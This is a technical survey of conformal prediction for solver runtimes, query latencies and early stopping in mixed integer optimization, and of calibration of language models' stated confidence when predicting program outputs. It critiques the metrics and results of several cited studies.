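The guarantee requires the 99 calibration errors and the new instance's error to be exchangeable, which Shafer and Vovk (2008) define in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* as every ordering being equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable. When all 100 errors are sorted from smallest to largest, the new error is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (ignoring ties). If its rank is 90 or lower, at most 89 calibration errors are smaller, so it doesn't exceed the 90th smallest of them and the interval covers the runtime.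 If its rank is 91 or higher, the interval doesn't cover the runtime. The probability of coverage is therefore 90/100.

This argument holds for any model. A useless model makes large errors on the calibration set, so its intervals are wide, but they still cover 90% of runtimes.

The calibration set can be small, but a finite 90% interval needs at least nine instances. With nine, the required rank is 9, so the method uses the largest error. With eight, the required rank is still 9, but there is no ninth error, so the interval has to be infinite. A finite 99% interval needs at least 99 instances.

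Shafer and Vovk stress that the 90% coverage probability describes the procedure, not any particular interval. The probability covers the draw of both the calibration set and the new instance. Each calibration set has its own fixed coverage on further instances. Across calibration sets, this coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points when the sets contain 99 instances, and 9 points when they contain nine.

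For satisfiability, the same procedure gives a set of answers instead of an interval. The set can contain "satisfiable", "unsatisfiable", both or neither. A set with both always contains the right answer but amounts to abstaining. Coverage counts these sets as correct, so the guarantee is less useful for selective prediction, where a user acts only on single answers. Suppose a predictor gives both answers for 60 of 100 formulas and a single answer for the other 40, of which 10 are wrong. Coverage is 90%, but a quarter of the single answers are wrong.

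### Coverage as an average over families

Conformal intervals guarantee only marginal coverage. With ten equally common instance families, the intervals could cover 97.8% of runtimes in nine of them and 20% in the tenth, and overall coverage would still be 90%.

When the family is known, the user can calibrate on it separately. Nine finished runs from a new family are enough for 90% intervals on that family, even if the model was fitted on completely different data. The intervals may be very wide, but the guarantee is as good as on a familiar family with nine calibration instances. This is difficult when nobody has yet run the solver on the new family, or when nine runs would take too long.

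Conformal intervals can carry a guarantee for new families if the families themselves are exchangeable. For 90% coverage, the user measures the prediction error on one random instance from each of at least nine families that were not used in training. With nine families, the largest error gives intervals that, by the same ranking argument, cover the runtime of a random instance from a new family at least 90% of the time. Extra formulas from the same nine families do not strengthen the guarantee, because it depends on the number of families. The seven families of G4SATBench would support intervals at the 87.5% level at most, with none left for training. Exchangeability is also a strong assumption, because a solver's future users may have different problems from the people who assembled the benchmark.

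### Reweighting the calibration errors

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extended the guarantee to covariate shift, where only the distribution of features changes. Each calibration instance gets a weight w(x), the ratio of how likely its features x are in the new distribution to how likely they were in the old one. Calibration instance i then counts for a share

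w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + ... + w(xₙ) + w(x))

of the total, where x is the new instance. The new instance has a share too, with w(x) on top of the fraction. Since its error is unknown, the method treats it as infinite. The half-width of the interval is the smallest error at which the accumulated shares reach 90%. If all weights are equal, this reduces to the ordinary rule.

For example, suppose 80% of the familiar formulas come from software verification and 20% from hardware verification, and that ordinary intervals cover 96% of the software formulas and 66% of the hardware formulas, or 90% overall. If the proportions are reversed in use, coverage falls to 72%. Weighting software formulas by 0.25 and hardware formulas by 4 restores the 90% guarantee.

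The weights make the calibration set less informative. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate the effective sample size with the rule of thumb (Σw)²/Σw². If 79 of the 99 calibration formulas come from software and 20 from hardware, the effective sample size is about 31, so coverage varies more from one calibration set to another.

They tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections, using linear regression and a target coverage of 90%. In each of 5,000 random splits, they resampled the test points so that some feature values became more common.

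| Test data and method | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| No shift, ordinary intervals | 90.2% |
| Shift, ordinary intervals | 82.2% |
| Shift, true weights | 90.8% |
| Shift, estimated weights | 91.0% |

To estimate the weights, they trained a classifier to distinguish old instances from new ones. An instance's weight is p/(1 − p), where p is the classifier's probability that the instance is new. For formulas, this would require many examples from the new source but no solver runs, since the classifier uses only features. The good result with estimated weights comes from a test with five features and a shift that one of the two classifiers could represent exactly. Estimating weights from the 138 features that Hutter and colleagues use for SAT would be much harder.

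### When the families do not overlap

A new instance that would have been rare in the old data has a large weight, so a large share of the total weight is placed at infinity. With 99 calibration instances of weight 1, a new instance of weight w has a share of w/(99 + w). This share exceeds 10% when w is above 11, and the 90% interval is then infinite. The method therefore gives no bound on the runtime of an instance that is more than 11 times as common in the new distribution as in the old.

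Large weights can also be a problem when few instances have them. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the weight is about 21 in one region and 0.99 everywhere else. The region's share of instances therefore grows from roughly 0.05% to 1%, and almost nothing else changes. Yet any bound that scales with the largest weight is as loose as if the calibration set were about 21 times smaller.

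Suppose every familiar formula has fewer than 10,000 variables and every new one has more than a million. The calibration instances then have weight zero, and new instances have infinite weight. The theorem of Tibshirani and colleagues excludes this case because it requires that any features the new distribution produces could also come from the old one. *KMM-CP* (2026), a later method for covariate shift, makes the same assumption.

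A user who estimates the weights anyway will usually get an infinite interval. In the wing experiment, a random forest sometimes gave a probability of 1 that a point was new, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. If a classifier separates the two families perfectly under this limit, the 99 calibration weights add up to 1 and the new instance has a weight of 99, which puts 99% of the total weight at infinity. The resulting infinite interval is at least not misleading, whereas a less accurate classifier would produce moderate weights and a finite interval with no guarantee.

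The user could make the families overlap by dropping features. A classifier given only the number of clauses per variable may have difficulty separating hardware formulas from software formulas. But with fewer features, the distribution of runtime given those features is less likely to be the same in both families, and reweighting can't correct for that difference. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) constructs weights for label shift in the same way, and these also work only if the shift is of the assumed kind.

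### How much coverage a shift can cost

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (Barber and colleagues, 2022) gives a bound that needs no assumption about the kind of shift. It uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Let R be the list of all errors, including the new one, and let Rⁱ be the list obtained when the new instance changes places with calibration instance i. If the user fixes weights in advance and w̃ᵢ is the normalized weight of instance i, then

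coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ · TV(R, Rⁱ).

If the instances are exchangeable, every distance is zero and the usual guarantee holds. The user can give less weight to instances that are probably out of date. Suppose 50 calibration runs come from before a solver upgrade, with a distance of 0.4, and 50 from after it, with a distance of 0.02. With equal weights, coverage could fall up to 21 percentage points below the target. If the user gives each older run a tenth of the weight of a newer one, it could fall by at most about 5 points.

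Barber and colleagues emphasise that the bound compares the model's errors, not the instances themselves. The distinction matters because instances can change much more than errors do. Suppose an optimisation problem has 100 costs, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and every cost in the new instances is multiplied by its own random factor between 1 and 1.2. Each cost then has a 9% chance of exceeding 1, so nearly every new instance contains a cost that was impossible before, and the distance between the old and new instances is over 0.999. A bound based on that distance permits coverage of zero, even though the model's errors may have hardly changed.

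The user can't calculate the distance between the errors without seeing errors from the new family. Before the first run on that family, the user can learn from the bound what could go wrong but can't compute its value.

### Adjusting after each miss

Adaptive methods use the outcomes as they arrive. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021), the user starts with the target miss rate α and changes the working rate αₜ after every prediction:

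αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it covered the outcome. With a target of 0.1 and a step size γ of 0.05, a miss reduces the working rate by 0.045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.005. Nine hits cancel one miss.

The long-run miss rate then approaches the target for any sequence of instances whatsoever. *When World Models Lie* (2026) notes that the result puts no constraint on the distribution that generates the data. Adding up the updates shows why. After T predictions, the number of misses is

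Tα + (α₁ − αₜ₊₁)/γ, with t = T.

The working rate can't fall far below zero, because once it reaches zero the interval becomes infinite and always contains the true value. In this example the rate stays above −0.045, so the second term is less than 2.9 and the first 100 predictions include at most 12 misses.

That guarantee is of limited use because infinite intervals count as hits. Suppose the prediction errors on a new family are all so much larger than those in the calibration set that every finite interval misses. If the user never updates the calibration set, the method eventually produces about nine infinite intervals for every finite one. Coverage is then 90%, although no finite interval is correct. Adding the new errors to the calibration set avoids this, because large errors then lead to wide but finite intervals.

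*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) makes the working rate more accurate over shorter periods. The earlier analysis of this accuracy required, among other conditions, that the size of the shift be known and that the prediction model never be refitted. The later method requires neither of these two.

All of these methods need feedback, which is complete only if the user lets every run finish. If the user skips instances because of their predicted intervals, there are no outcomes for those instances, and predictions that were too pessimistic can't be corrected. Stopping a run is less harmful, because a run that has passed the upper end of its interval is already a known miss.

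### Intervals from unfinished runs

If a run is censored, for example because the solver was stopped after an hour, the prediction error needed for calibration is unknown. *Conformalized Survival Analysis* (2021) addresses this problem for medical data with intervals intended to guarantee coverage of the uncensored survival time, which for a solver is the time it would have taken without the cutoff. DistNet's censored likelihood can fill in the missing part of a runtime distribution only by assuming its shape. Conformal methods are designed to avoid such assumptions, which limits what they can offer.

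A lower limit on the runtime is easy to compute. Each calibration run's predicted runtime is divided by its actual runtime, with stopped runs counted as finishing at the cutoff. If the 90th smallest of 99 such ratios is 5, a new instance with a predicted runtime of 1,000 seconds gets a lower limit of 200 seconds. Counting stopped runs this way makes their ratios too large, which can only lower the limit, so coverage is still at least 90%.

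To compute an upper bound on runtime safely, one counts the error of a stopped run as infinite. With 99 calibration runs, the 90% bound is then finite only if at most nine of them were stopped. About half or more of MiniSat's runs on the competition formulas of Hutter and colleagues reached the one-hour time limit, so this method would give no finite upper bound there. A user deciding when to give up would most want an upper bound for those instances.

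### Latency bounds for database queries

A database system translates each query into a plan, which specifies details such as the order in which to combine tables. Learned query optimizers use a trained model to build or select the plan. Their plans can be faster on average than those of conventional optimizers, but they occasionally choose an extremely slow one. Liu, Giridhara and Sabek (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Verifiable Learned Query Optimization*, put conformal intervals around a plan's predicted latency, or execution time.

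They tested three optimizers, including Balsa, which builds plans step by step, and RTOS, which chooses the join order. The main workload was the Join Order Benchmark, 113 queries about a film database. They trained on 33 queries and randomly split the other 80 into equal calibration and test sets 1,000 times. With a target of 90%, the most frequent coverage across the splits was at or slightly above the target, as expected for exchangeable data.

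The intervals were wide. Liu and colleagues measure errors in milliseconds, not on a log scale, so quick and slow plans get the same margin. They also calculate separate margins for different patterns of operations, and the average margin for Balsa's three most common patterns was 3,056 milliseconds. A plan predicted to take 100 milliseconds would get an upper limit of over three seconds. When a pattern never occurred in calibration, their plan search uses the largest margin of any known pattern, which is cautious but not covered by the theorem.

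For a practical test, they used a related check that raises an alarm if it can't guarantee a latency below two seconds for the plan Balsa is still building. The system then hands the query to PostgreSQL's conventional optimizer. The check flagged 10 queries. PostgreSQL's plan was faster for seven of them, reducing their total latency by 22%, and Balsa's was faster for the other three.

Unlike most of the work on solvers, this study measured coverage on different workloads. Liu and colleagues calibrated on 300 plans from the Join Order Benchmark and tested on two other sets of queries:

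| Optimizer | New workload | Target | Coverage, ordinary intervals | Coverage, adjusted intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balsa | Large queries from hand-made templates | 80% | About 62% | About 80% |
| RTOS | Synthetic queries joining three tables | 55% | About 20% | 55% |

The second loss is larger, although the new queries are simpler than most of the calibration queries. Even a shift to easier instances can therefore severely reduce coverage if the model's cost estimates no longer match actual latencies.

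The adjustment raises the target to allow for the total variation distance between the distributions of the old and new errors. For Balsa, Liu and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.074 and allowed for 0.08, so they used about the 88th percentile of the calibration errors instead of the 80th. For RTOS, they estimated a distance of 0.249 and used about the 80th percentile instead of the 55th.

These estimates look too small. The distance takes an interval's misses into account, so coverage shouldn't fall by more than the distance, apart from sampling noise. Coverage fell by about 0.18 for Balsa and 0.35 for RTOS. One possible reason is that the distance was estimated from smoothed versions of both distributions, and smoothing tends to make them look more alike. The adjusted intervals reached their targets in both cases, but the theory doesn't guarantee that with allowances this small.

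The adjustment also requires latencies measured on the new workload, which a user facing that workload doesn't have. Liu and colleagues estimated the distance from 500 plans drawn from the old and new workloads, with their actual latencies. A user who has measured latencies on the new workload can calibrate on them and get the ordinary guarantee without estimating any distance.

### Stopping an optimisation solver early

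A mixed integer programming solver minimising an objective tracks the value of the best solution it has found and a lower bound on the value of any solution. It stops when the two are nearly equal. It often finds the best solution long before then and spends the remaining time proving that no better one exists. In one power grid problem, the solver found the optimum after 57 seconds and stopped at nearly 120. In *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization*, Clarke and Stellato (2026) train a network to recognise when the current solution is good enough, so that the run can end before the proof is complete. The stopping rule in the previous section instead abandons runs that have no answer.

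The network estimates how far the current solution is from the optimum, using the two bounds, their recent averages, the elapsed time and the number of search nodes. The solver stops when the estimate falls to a threshold κ, which Clarke and Stellato set conformally using 100 calibration instances. For each instance, they find when the solver first had a solution within 0.1% of the optimum and record the lowest estimate the network had given up to then. A threshold above that value would have stopped the run too early. They set κ to the fifth-lowest recorded value, so that at least 96 of the 100 runs would have ended with a good enough solution. By the ranking argument, a new instance then succeeds with probability at least 96/101, or 95%.

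Each calibration instance contributes one number for its whole run, so the solver can consult the network hundreds of times without increasing the chance of error. If the user instead stopped at the first estimate below 0.1%, a single mistaken estimate at any point would end the run too soon.

Clarke and Stellato trained on 800 instances from each of six problem families and tested the method with Gurobi and another commercial solver, COPT. "Success" in the table is the share of test instances solved to within 0.1% of the optimum.

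| Problem family | Mean time, Gurobi alone / stopped early | Time saved, Gurobi | Success, Gurobi | Time saved, COPT | Success, COPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 15.6 s / 3.7 s | 76% | 98% | 37% | 100% |
| Generalized independent set | 37.0 s / 34.0 s | 8% | 96% | 11% | 85% |
| Power transmission switching | 431.8 s / 96.2 s | 78% | 96.4% | 15% | 78.6% |
| Freight network design | 245.2 s / 83.9 s | 66% | 96% | 27% | 80% |
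| Maximum independent set | 221.0 s / 11.7 s | 95% | 97% | 28% | 91% |
| Minimum vertex cover | 126.7 s / 14.3 s | 89% | 88% | 24% | 98% |

The reduction exceeds 60% on five families, not the six claimed in the abstract, and only with Gurobi. With COPT, no reduction exceeds 37%, and the gap between solution and proof that can be exploited is larger in some families than in others.

The success rates are more surprising, because the test instances come from the same families as the calibration instances. With 100 instances in each set, chance alone would produce a rate of 88% or lower in about one of every 30 experiments, so Gurobi's vertex cover result isn't alarming as one of twelve results. A rate of 80% would occur less than once in a thousand experiments, and COPT also falls well short on two other families. Clarke and Stellato don't discuss the shortfall.

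A second experiment, which set the threshold from calibration sets of different sizes on four families with generators, offers a partial clue. With 20 instances, the theorem's threshold should succeed at least 95% of the time on average, but the observed averages were between 89% and 91%. A program that interpolated between the two lowest values, as standard quantile functions do, would succeed about 91% of the time. But with 100 calibration instances, interpolation would lower the success rate by only about one percentage point, so it can't explain a rate of 80%.

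The guarantee holds for any predictor, not just the network. A simple rule based only on how much the best solution had improved in the last five seconds, with a threshold calibrated in the same way, was faster than the network on three of the six families. On maximum independent set, however, the rule took 208 seconds, compared with 12 for the network.

Collecting the data is slow because the solver has to finish every training and calibration instance. For maximum independent set with Gurobi, 900 complete runs take about 55 hours. Saving 209 seconds per instance, the user recovers that time after about 950 new instances. A new family of instances might need only the 100 calibration runs, if the old network is still good enough to save time there.

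### A changed generator

Clarke and Stellato tested a changed distribution for four families. They multiplied the random continuous parameters of the test instances by factors between 1 and 1 + p, with p up to 0.2, and left the training and calibration instances unchanged. They report that the average distance from the optimum did not systematically increase, and call this consistent with their theorem that coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions.

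They don't report the success rate under the shift, but the averages imply a minimum. If more than 10% of solutions were over 0.1% from the optimum, the average distance would exceed 0.01%. The last column of this table gives the minimum for each family, calculated the same way.

| Problem family | Average distance, no change | Average distance, p = 0.2 | Lowest possible success rate, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
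| Maximum independent set | 0.007% | 0.004% | About 96% |
| Facility location | 0.020% | 0.010% | About 90% |
| Minimum vertex cover | 0.031% | 0.024% | About 76% |
| Generalized independent set | 0.055% | 0.075% | About 25% |

For maximum independent set, the 95% target must still have been met after the change. It may also have been met in the other families, but the averages can't establish that. The shift is also mild, since the new instances come from the same generator and have the same structure. Nobody applied a threshold from one family to another, for example from facility location to freight networks, where the total variation bound gives no useful guarantee. Clarke and Stellato warn that distribution shift may degrade performance.

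*Tightening Optimality Gap with Confidence through Conformal Prediction* (2025) also uses conformal prediction, to turn a solver's two bounds into a tighter interval, so that someone with many runs in progress can judge which would benefit from more computing time. If the intervals were too narrow on a new family of problems, that person would give too little time to runs that still need it.

### Warning signs before the first run

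A user who has no outcomes from a new family can still compare its features with those of the old families, or examine the model. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) compared these approaches on eight supply chain prediction tasks that all underwent the same shift, the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage barely changed on some tasks and collapsed on others. Standard shift detectors, which compare distributions, flagged a shift on every task and couldn't distinguish the harmless cases from the catastrophic ones.

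The model's reliance on a single feature was more informative. Lee measured this as the top feature's share of the model's total feature importance. Across 16 tasks in nine domains, models with a higher share tended to lose more coverage. The reason may be that when a shift changes what the top feature means, the model has little other information to use. A SAT classifier that relies mostly on the number of clauses would be an example.

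The measure requires neither new outcomes nor new instances, so a user could calculate it before deployment. But it only partly generalized to nine further data sets, and it did not detect a different kind of failure in neural networks. Lee studied gradient-boosted classifiers, which build many small decision trees in sequence, so the measure would need separate testing on regression models that predict runtime. It indicates which models are fragile, but not what coverage any of them will have on a particular new family.

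## Language models' stated confidence in predicted program outputs, 2022 to 2026

The predictors in earlier sections learned from many solved instances of a particular kind. A user can ask a language model, without first training it on such instances, what an unfamiliar program returns for a given input and how likely the answer is to be right. The answer can be any string, so the confidence is the probability that the model's answer is correct.

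### Where the confidence comes from

A language model writes its answer as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each one. Spiess and colleagues turn these probabilities into a confidence by either averaging or multiplying them. If an answer has 30 tokens with a probability of 0.98 each, the average is 0.98 but the product is 0.55. Both measure how likely the text is rather than how likely the answer is to be correct. For example, a model may split its probability between writing a list with spaces and without them, although both versions are right.

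The user can also ask the model to write a percentage next to its answer, which is the verbalized confidence defined earlier. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relies on this method because it works even when the provider doesn't release token probabilities.

Another option is to ask again once the answer is there. The model can take a second look in the same conversation and revise its confidence, or a fresh copy of the model, with no memory of the conversation, can judge the answer. The judge may write a percentage. It may also reply "true" or "false", in which case Spiess and colleagues use the probability of the token "true" as the confidence. (Agreement among several sampled answers, a further source, comes up in a later section.)

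### From arithmetic to generated code

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained GPT-3 to state a confidence with its answers to arithmetic questions. The training questions were additions and subtractions, and the target confidence for each was GPT-3's accuracy on questions of the same type. They tested the model on other tasks, including multiplication and division, and reported that it stayed moderately calibrated. This early test of stated confidence under a change of task was fairly easy, because larger numbers make all of these tasks harder, so a simple rule based on the size of the numbers could also work on the new tasks.

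Spiess and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2 on completing a line in a real project, writing a whole function from its description, and repairing a one-line bug. Most of the raw confidences did worse than a constant forecast at the base rate. GPT-3.5's line completions passed the tests 33% of the time, so a constant forecast of 0.33 would have a Brier score of 0.22. GPT-3.5's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.43, which gives a skill score of −0.92. The best raw skill score for any model, task and source of confidence was about 0.05.

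The usual repair is Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to examples with known outcomes. If p is the raw confidence, the scaled one is

1 / (1 + e^(−(A·p + B))),

where A and B are the values that give the best log score on those examples. With A = 4 and B = −3, for example, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.69 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.45. (Spiess and colleagues apply the curve to the logarithm of the confidence instead of the confidence itself.) As long as A is positive, scaling can correct overconfidence but leaves the order of the answers unchanged.

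If the raw confidence contains no information about correctness, the best fit has A near zero and assigns every answer a confidence equal to the base rate, which brings the ECE close to zero. Spiess and colleagues call this bucket collapse and omit the ECE wherever the skill score is below 0.05. Across all their tests, scaling cut the average ECE from 0.32 to 0.03, but the skill score stayed at or near zero in many of them.

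The scaling carried over well between two sets of function-writing problems. GPT-3.5's average skill was 0.12 with scaling fitted on the other set, compared with 0.14 with scaling fitted on the same set. But applying scaling fitted on line completion to whole functions lowered the average skill from 0.12 to −1.28 and raised the ECE from 0.08 to 0.54.

The base rates explain part of this failure. GPT-3.5 passed the tests on 33% of the lines but on 65% and 72% of the functions in the two sets, so a constant forecast of 0.33 would have a skill of about −0.6 on the functions. The actual result was about twice as bad, probably because the confidence in this test was the product of the token probabilities. Functions have many more tokens than lines, so their products are much smaller, and a curve fitted on lines maps small products to low probabilities of passing.

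### Six models predict what programs do

*Open the Oyster* applies these methods to predictions about program execution. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-Chat (V3), DeepSeek-Reasoner (R1), three sizes of Qwen3, and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

They used two benchmarks. REval has 3,152 questions about 154 Python functions, divided into four tasks:

- Code coverage: does a given line run for this input?
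- Program state: what are the type and value of a variable at a given point?
- Execution path: which line runs next?
- Output: what does the function return?

In one example, a function checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. The question is whether the line "return True" runs for the list 1.0, 2.0, 3.9, 2.2 and a threshold of 0.05. It doesn't, because the closest two numbers are 0.2 apart. The second benchmark, CRUXEval, has 800 short Python functions. In one task, the model predicts a function's output from its input, and in the other it predicts an input that would produce a given output.

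Each model gave its answer together with its confidence as a percentage. Wang and colleagues then asked for two more confidence ratings for the same answer. For the "reassess" confidence, they told the model to imagine that its answer was wrong, consider why, and state its confidence again. For the "reflective" confidence, a fresh copy of the model judged the question and answer as someone else's work.

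### What the measures reward

Two of the study's three measures are misleading. The one that Wang and colleagues call ECE is the average absolute difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, coded 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It involves no grouping by confidence, so it isn't the ECE that Guo and colleagues defined. If a model is right with probability a and always states p, its expected value is

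a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p = a + p(1 − 2a).

Lower scores are meant to be better, but when a model's accuracy is above one half, its expected score falls as its stated confidence rises, so it scores best by claiming certainty. At 70% accuracy, a calibrated confidence of 0.7 scores 0.42 and an overconfident 1.0 scores 0.30.

The measure can also get worse when calibration succeeds. If an answer's stated probability of being right, p, equals its true probability, the expected absolute difference between p and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) is 2p(1 − p), twice the expected Brier score. After Platt scaling, nearly every "ECE" in the study's tables is about twice the corresponding Brier score. On code coverage, scaling lowered DeepSeek-Chat's Brier score from 0.093 to 0.091 but raised its "ECE" from 0.143 to 0.181.

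The performance score resembles the skill score of Spiess and colleagues, but its baseline is m(1 − m), where m is the model's mean confidence, when it should use the accuracy instead. A model with a mean confidence near 100% therefore has a tiny baseline and gets an enormous negative score. A model whose confidence is far too low can get a positive score even if its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, as the last row of this table shows.

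| Accuracy | Confidence stated every time | True ECE | "ECE" in the study | Brier score | Performance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.70 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 70% | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Undefined |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

The third measure, the Brier score, is sound, but it depends heavily on accuracy. A model that is right 97% of the time can score 0.03 by always stating a confidence of 0.97.

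### Accuracy explains most of the scores

Wang and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.032 for DeepSeek-Reasoner on code coverage and 0.232 on execution path. The accuracies needed to interpret these scores aren't listed in their results tables but can be estimated from them. Dividing the Brier score by one minus the performance score gives m(1 − m), from which the mean confidence m can be calculated. After Platt scaling, the mean confidence is close to the accuracy, so the same calculation on the scaled results approximates the accuracy. The next table uses these estimates, and its last column gives the Brier score of a constant forecast equal to the accuracy. Each cell lists DeepSeek-Reasoner first and DeepSeek-Chat second.

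| Task | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Brier score | Brier score of constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code coverage | 97% / 90% | 96% / 95% | 0.032 / 0.093 | 0.031 / 0.090 |
| Program state | 89% / 79% | 95% / 94% | 0.099 / 0.182 | 0.097 / 0.167 |
| Execution path | 73% / 63% | 93% / 94% | 0.232 / 0.326 | 0.199 / 0.233 |
| Output, REval | 97% / 88% | 95% / 92% | 0.027 / 0.105 | 0.027 / 0.109 |
| Input, CRUXEval | 98% / 72% | 97% / 87% | 0.018 / 0.201 | 0.021 / 0.200 |
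| Output, CRUXEval | 98% / 66% | 98% / 90% | 0.017 / 0.257 | 0.021 / 0.223 |

DeepSeek-Reasoner's mean confidence is between 93% and 98% on every task. This is well calibrated on average for tasks where its accuracy is also in that range, but 20 points too high on execution path. Its Brier score on code coverage is excellent but no better than the constant's, so its confidences on that task barely helped identify the wrong answers. The model clearly beat the constant only on CRUXEval.

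Both benchmarks include output prediction, so together they show what happens when the task stays the same and the programs change.

| Model | REval: accuracy / mean confidence | CRUXEval: accuracy / mean confidence | Brier score, REval / CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 97% / 95% | 98% / 98% | 0.027 / 0.017 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 88% / 92% | 66% / 90% | 0.105 / 0.257 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95% / 93% | 56% / 87% | 0.046 / 0.317 |
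| Qwen3-14B | 95% / 94% | 50% / 92% | 0.048 / 0.420 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68% / 96% | 32% / 79% | 0.303 / 0.418 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67% / 93% | 45% / 93% | 0.277 / 0.477 |

Qwen3-32B's stated confidence is accurate on average on REval. On CRUXEval, its accuracy is 39 points lower, but its confidence is only 6 points lower. Differences in the wording of the questions, as well as in the programs, may have affected these results.

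### Asking again

On DeepSeek-Reasoner's CRUXEval outputs, the reassess prompt raised the performance score from 0.258 to 0.752, which Wang and colleagues call a notable positive effect. The Brier score stayed at 0.017. Across the 36 combinations of six models and six tasks, the reassess prompt improved the Brier score in 16, worsened it in 18 and left it unchanged in two. The fresh judge improved it in 18 and worsened it in 18.

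The reassess prompt tends to lower confidence whether or not the answer is right. This helped GPT-3.5, which was overconfident on all six tasks. But Qwen3-14B was right about 95% of the time on code coverage, and its mean confidence was about the same. After the prompt, its mean confidence fell to about 50% and its Brier score rose from 0.048 to 0.285. A user with a new family of programs can't tell in advance whether the model is overconfident on them, and so whether the prompt will help.

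Mei and colleagues also found mixed results when they asked reasoning models factual and scientific questions. In their version, the model is given its earlier reasoning in a fresh session and checks it for flaws. Averaged over models, a neutral request to reconsider slightly increased the ECE, while an explicit request to find flaws reduced it. The improvement came from o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's calibration got worse.

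### Scaling within one benchmark

Wang and colleagues divided each set of questions into five parts, fitted A and B on four of them, and tested the curve on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested it on every part. This five-fold procedure ensures that the curve is never tested on outcomes used to fit it. Like the cross-validation in earlier studies, it doesn't test distribution shift, because all five parts come from the same benchmark. REval has about 20 questions per function, so unless the split kept each function's questions together, the test questions were about functions that also appeared in the fitting data.

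The largest gains in the study's abstract all come from GPT-3.5 on the execution path task, where it was right about 16% of the time but stated an average confidence of 95%. The reassess prompt followed by Platt scaling lowered its Brier score from 0.764 to 0.136 and raised its performance score by 15.084. The scaled confidence was nearly constant at 16%, so it shows that GPT-3.5 is bad at this task but not which answers to trust. Its Brier score is also better than the 0.187 for DeepSeek-Reasoner's scaled confidence on the same task, because GPT-3.5 is wrong so often that it is easy to predict whether an answer is correct.

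Such collapse was common. After scaling, the mean confidence is close to the accuracy, so the performance score becomes an ordinary skill score. For the confidence stated with the answer, this score reached 0.05 in only 13 of the 36 cases. The highest score from any prompt was 0.279, for the fresh judge on DeepSeek-Reasoner's CRUXEval outputs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that scaling moves the confidences closer together, which makes it harder for developers to decide what to check. They also warn that scaling can introduce new biases if the calibration set differs from the programs encountered in use.

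The reported results suggest how large such a bias could be. Scaling Qwen3-32B's confidence on REval outputs gives almost every answer a confidence of about 95%. If the same scaling curve also gave about 95% to the model's CRUXEval answers, of which 56% were right, the Brier score on CRUXEval would be about 0.40, compared with 0.317 for the unscaled confidence.

### Does longer reasoning improve calibration?

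Wang and colleagues concluded from DeepSeek-Reasoner's better scores that reasoning makes confidence more reliable, but Mei and colleagues write in their abstract that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident. Some studies of this question compare models with different training, while others make one model reason for longer.

In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary models with reasoning models trained either to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning (distillation) or by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for solving problems. They used the proper binned expected calibration error (ECE). Their tasks include competition mathematics problems (AIME), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and obscure factual questions (SimpleQA), but not predicting program outputs.

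| Change of model | Task | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 to R1 | AIME | 23% to 68% | 0.570 to 0.136 |
| DeepSeek-V3 to R1 | GPQA | 49% to 69% | 0.354 to 0.082 |
| Qwen2.5-32B to its distilled version | AIME | 10% to 66% | 0.752 to 0.240 |
| Distilled version to Skywork-32B (reinforcement learning) | AIME | 66% to 51% | 0.240 to 0.183 |
| Qwen2.5-32B to its distilled version | SimpleQA | 5% to 7% | 0.623 to 0.702 |

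In the first row, the improvement probably came mostly from higher accuracy rather than a change in confidence. If both models were overconfident throughout, each had a mean confidence of about 80%, and R1's accuracy was much closer to that figure. The same happened with program outputs, where DeepSeek-Chat and DeepSeek-Reasoner had almost the same mean confidence on execution path, but the reasoning model was right more often. A model like this will be badly overconfident again on any family of programs that it can't trace correctly.

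Higher accuracy can't explain Skywork's better ECE on AIME, because its accuracy was lower than the distilled model's. Its AUROC also rose, from about 0.81 to 0.93. AUROC is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, and guessing gives 0.5. Reinforcement learning can therefore make stated confidence more informative, at least on mathematics, which Skywork was trained on.

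On factual questions, where reasoning can't supply a missing fact, the distilled models were worse calibrated than the ordinary ones. They also rarely declined to answer. Over two sets of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B left 2,492 unanswered, while its distilled version left only 76. R1 was better calibrated than V3 even on these questions, but its ECE on SimpleQA was still 0.324.

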